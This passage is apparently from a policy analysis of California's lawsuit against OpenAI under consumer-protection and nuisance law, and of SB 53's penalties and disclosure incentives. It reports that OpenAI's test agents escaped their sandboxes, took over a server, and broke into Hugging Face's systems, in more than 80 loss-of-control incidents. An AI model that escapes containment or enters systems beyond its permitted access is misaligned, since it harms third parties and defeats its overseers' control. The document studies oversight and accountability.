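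On 21 August OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthen security throughout development. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law.

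OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, which would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That describes the attack on Hugging Face, but it may not cover a near miss like the one in June, when agents took over one of OpenAI's own servers.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's justice department opened a formal investigation into the breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Bonta sued the company in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out the state's allegations.

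The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. These assurances included robust monitoring and sandboxes, or sealed test environments, strong enough to stop a model from breaking out. The state calls the assurances misleading to both customers and the public. It also alleges that OpenAI:

- broke its own internal policies and pressed on with tests despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models
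- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the breach, that its agents had escaped
- deliberately left safeguards out of experimental models that it builds into released ones
- obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages

OpenAI's own technical report supports the allegation about missed signs because it describes the alert of 27 June and the decision to let the test continue. OpenAI has also been open about removing safeguards to measure what its models can do. The allegation about internal policies is harder to assess because the complaint's introduction doesn't identify the policies OpenAI allegedly broke. The introduction also doesn't mention the missing risk tiers or the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

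The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI said in its technical report that it found the evidence itself and then told Hugging Face. The difference affects how much credit OpenAI deserves for detecting the attack, though on either account it recognised the attack days too late.

The state also says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If the figure is right, OpenAI was keeping most of these incidents from the public, even though it had started to publish reports on some.

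The number is hard to interpret without more detail. The introduction doesn't define loss of control, so the incidents could range from an agent posting a message on a website to a break-in. It also doesn't give the number of tests OpenAI ran. Eighty incidents in a thousand tests would be alarming, but eighty in ten million might mean OpenAI was good at catching rare failures. The state complains that OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about the full set of incidents.

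### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The older laws have several advantages for the state.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
| Which statements count | Those about catastrophic risk or the company's framework | Any business statement likely to mislead the public |
| Good-faith exception | Yes | No |
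| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation |
| Can a court order the company to change its practices? | The law provides only for a penalty | Yes |

The Unfair Competition Law's smaller maximum penalty may matter less than it seems, because a court can count many violations when a misleading claim reaches many people. At the maximum of $2,500 per violation, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. The maximum for 100,000 violations would be $250 million, though a judge could award far less.

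The Unfair Competition Law can also apply to disclosures that are literally true but misleading. For example, OpenAI's March statement about monitoring its coding agents may have been accurate, but a court could still find that it misled the public about how closely OpenAI watched its models in general.

In its public nuisance claim, California argues that testing dangerous models without adequate containment threatens the public, whatever OpenAI has said about safety. The state could therefore win on this claim without a court deciding whether OpenAI's disclosures were misleading.

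SB 53 doesn't protect OpenAI from either claim, because it leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact. The state could also use SB 53 indirectly through the Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break another law.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI labs have found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic, Meta and Google have indeed admitted that their models entered other organisations' systems, but that doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. In the statement that Barmann and NPR quote, OpenAI doesn't dispute the figure of 80. The case is less than three weeks old, so the allegations remain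 untested.

### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Fifteen other attorneys general had written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they said OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including staff complaints about safeguards and all records of how it discovered the breach. They also told it to protect whistleblowers.

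These records could show what OpenAI knew when it made its public statements, which is the hardest thing for outsiders to establish. The letter doesn't require OpenAI to hand them over, but if a lawsuit followed, a court could penalise the company for destroying them.

The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that the testing was safe. If OpenAI stopped for long, it would know less about how dangerous its models were and have less to report in its system cards.

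Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe, Barmann reports. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic warned of significant costs. The FTC's involvement means companies may have to defend their safety claims under federal law too, even without a new AI law from Congress, though a subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing.

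### Does a $1 million penalty deter concealment?

A company can expect to profit from concealing a failure when the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. The table applies this to the earlier example of a company that keeps a $10 million contract by hiding a bad test result, assuming the company has annual revenue of $10 billion. It considers only the legal penalty for a single violation and treats a euro as worth a dollar.

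| Law | Maximum penalty | Chance of discovery needed to deter concealment |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | Even certain discovery isn't enough |
| SB 53 before the penalty was cut | $10 million | 100% |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | Even certain discovery isn't enough |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 3.3% |

With a 5% chance of discovery, a $1 million penalty under SB 53 amounts to an expected $50,000, so it would take 200 separate violations for the expected penalties to match the $10 million gain. Even the smallest companies covered by the law's main duties, with revenue just above $500 million, take in more than $1 million a day. A company could also find it much cheaper to break its own framework and pay the penalty than to delay a major model for a month as the framework required.

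This calculation understates the deterrent, because a company that breaks SB 53 may face bad publicity, years of litigation and lost customers as well as the penalty. The most damaging outcome of California's suit for OpenAI could be a court order restricting how it tests models.

SB 53 also makes violations more likely to be discovered. A company can't stop employees who manage serious risks from taking evidence of a violation or a grave danger to the attorney general, and can't retaliate against them if they do. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The protections don't cover staff who aren't responsible for such risks, and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. Still,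 raising the chance of discovery from 5% to 50%, for example, would increase the expected penalty as much as raising the cap to $10 million.

### Does liability make companies more truthful or more guarded?

A company that may have to defend a statement in court has good reason to check it first. EU companies, for example, wrote more accurately about climate risk in their audited accounts than they did elsewhere, and AI companies may respond similarly. OpenAI has published its system cards on time since SB 53 took effect, though it had published some on time before.

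But a company can reduce its liability by promising less. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so a firm commitment carries more legal risk than a vague one. Two OpenAI policies are consistent with this. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote with legal requirements in mind, it promises to use risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable".

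OpenAI names the newer document as its framework under SB 53, which could make the firmer promise in the Preparedness Framework harder to enforce. But a court might decide that the Preparedness Framework also counts, because SB 53 defines a framework as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the older document seems to fit that definition.

The timing of two rewrites is weak evidence that liability made policies vaguer. Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and described its new goals as "nonbinding". A lawyer worried about liability might have recommended both changes, but Anthropic gave other reasons for the rewrite and also used it to promise regular risk reports. Vague policies also existed before the law did, such as xAI's 2025 description of procedures it "may utilize".

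The reason to worry is stronger for voluntary incident reports. NPR reports that California drew on OpenAI's own disclosures for its lawsuit, including incident reports that the company had published voluntarily. Other companies may conclude that not publishing such reports is safer. Tim Laseter, quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), warned that the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities for fear of automatic punishment. Dye's model of penalties for withholding information makes a similar prediction.

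The figure of 80 incidents complicates this argument. OpenAI hadn't published it before the state began investigating, so its voluntary disclosures were already leaving out a lot. The figure came out because of legal pressure, but the state says this pressure also made OpenAI guarded about the details.

The effect of liability on disclosure probably depends on whether a law requires the disclosure. SB 53 penalises a company for failing to publish a required report as well as for publishing a misleading one, so silence doesn't protect it. But a company can legally stay silent about a near miss that falls outside the law's definition of an incident, and publishing gives prosecutors evidence. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive to stay silent by requiring reports of near misses and setting lower penalties for companies that come forward first. SB 53 bases the penalty on the severity of the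 violation and doesn't mention whether the company reported it.
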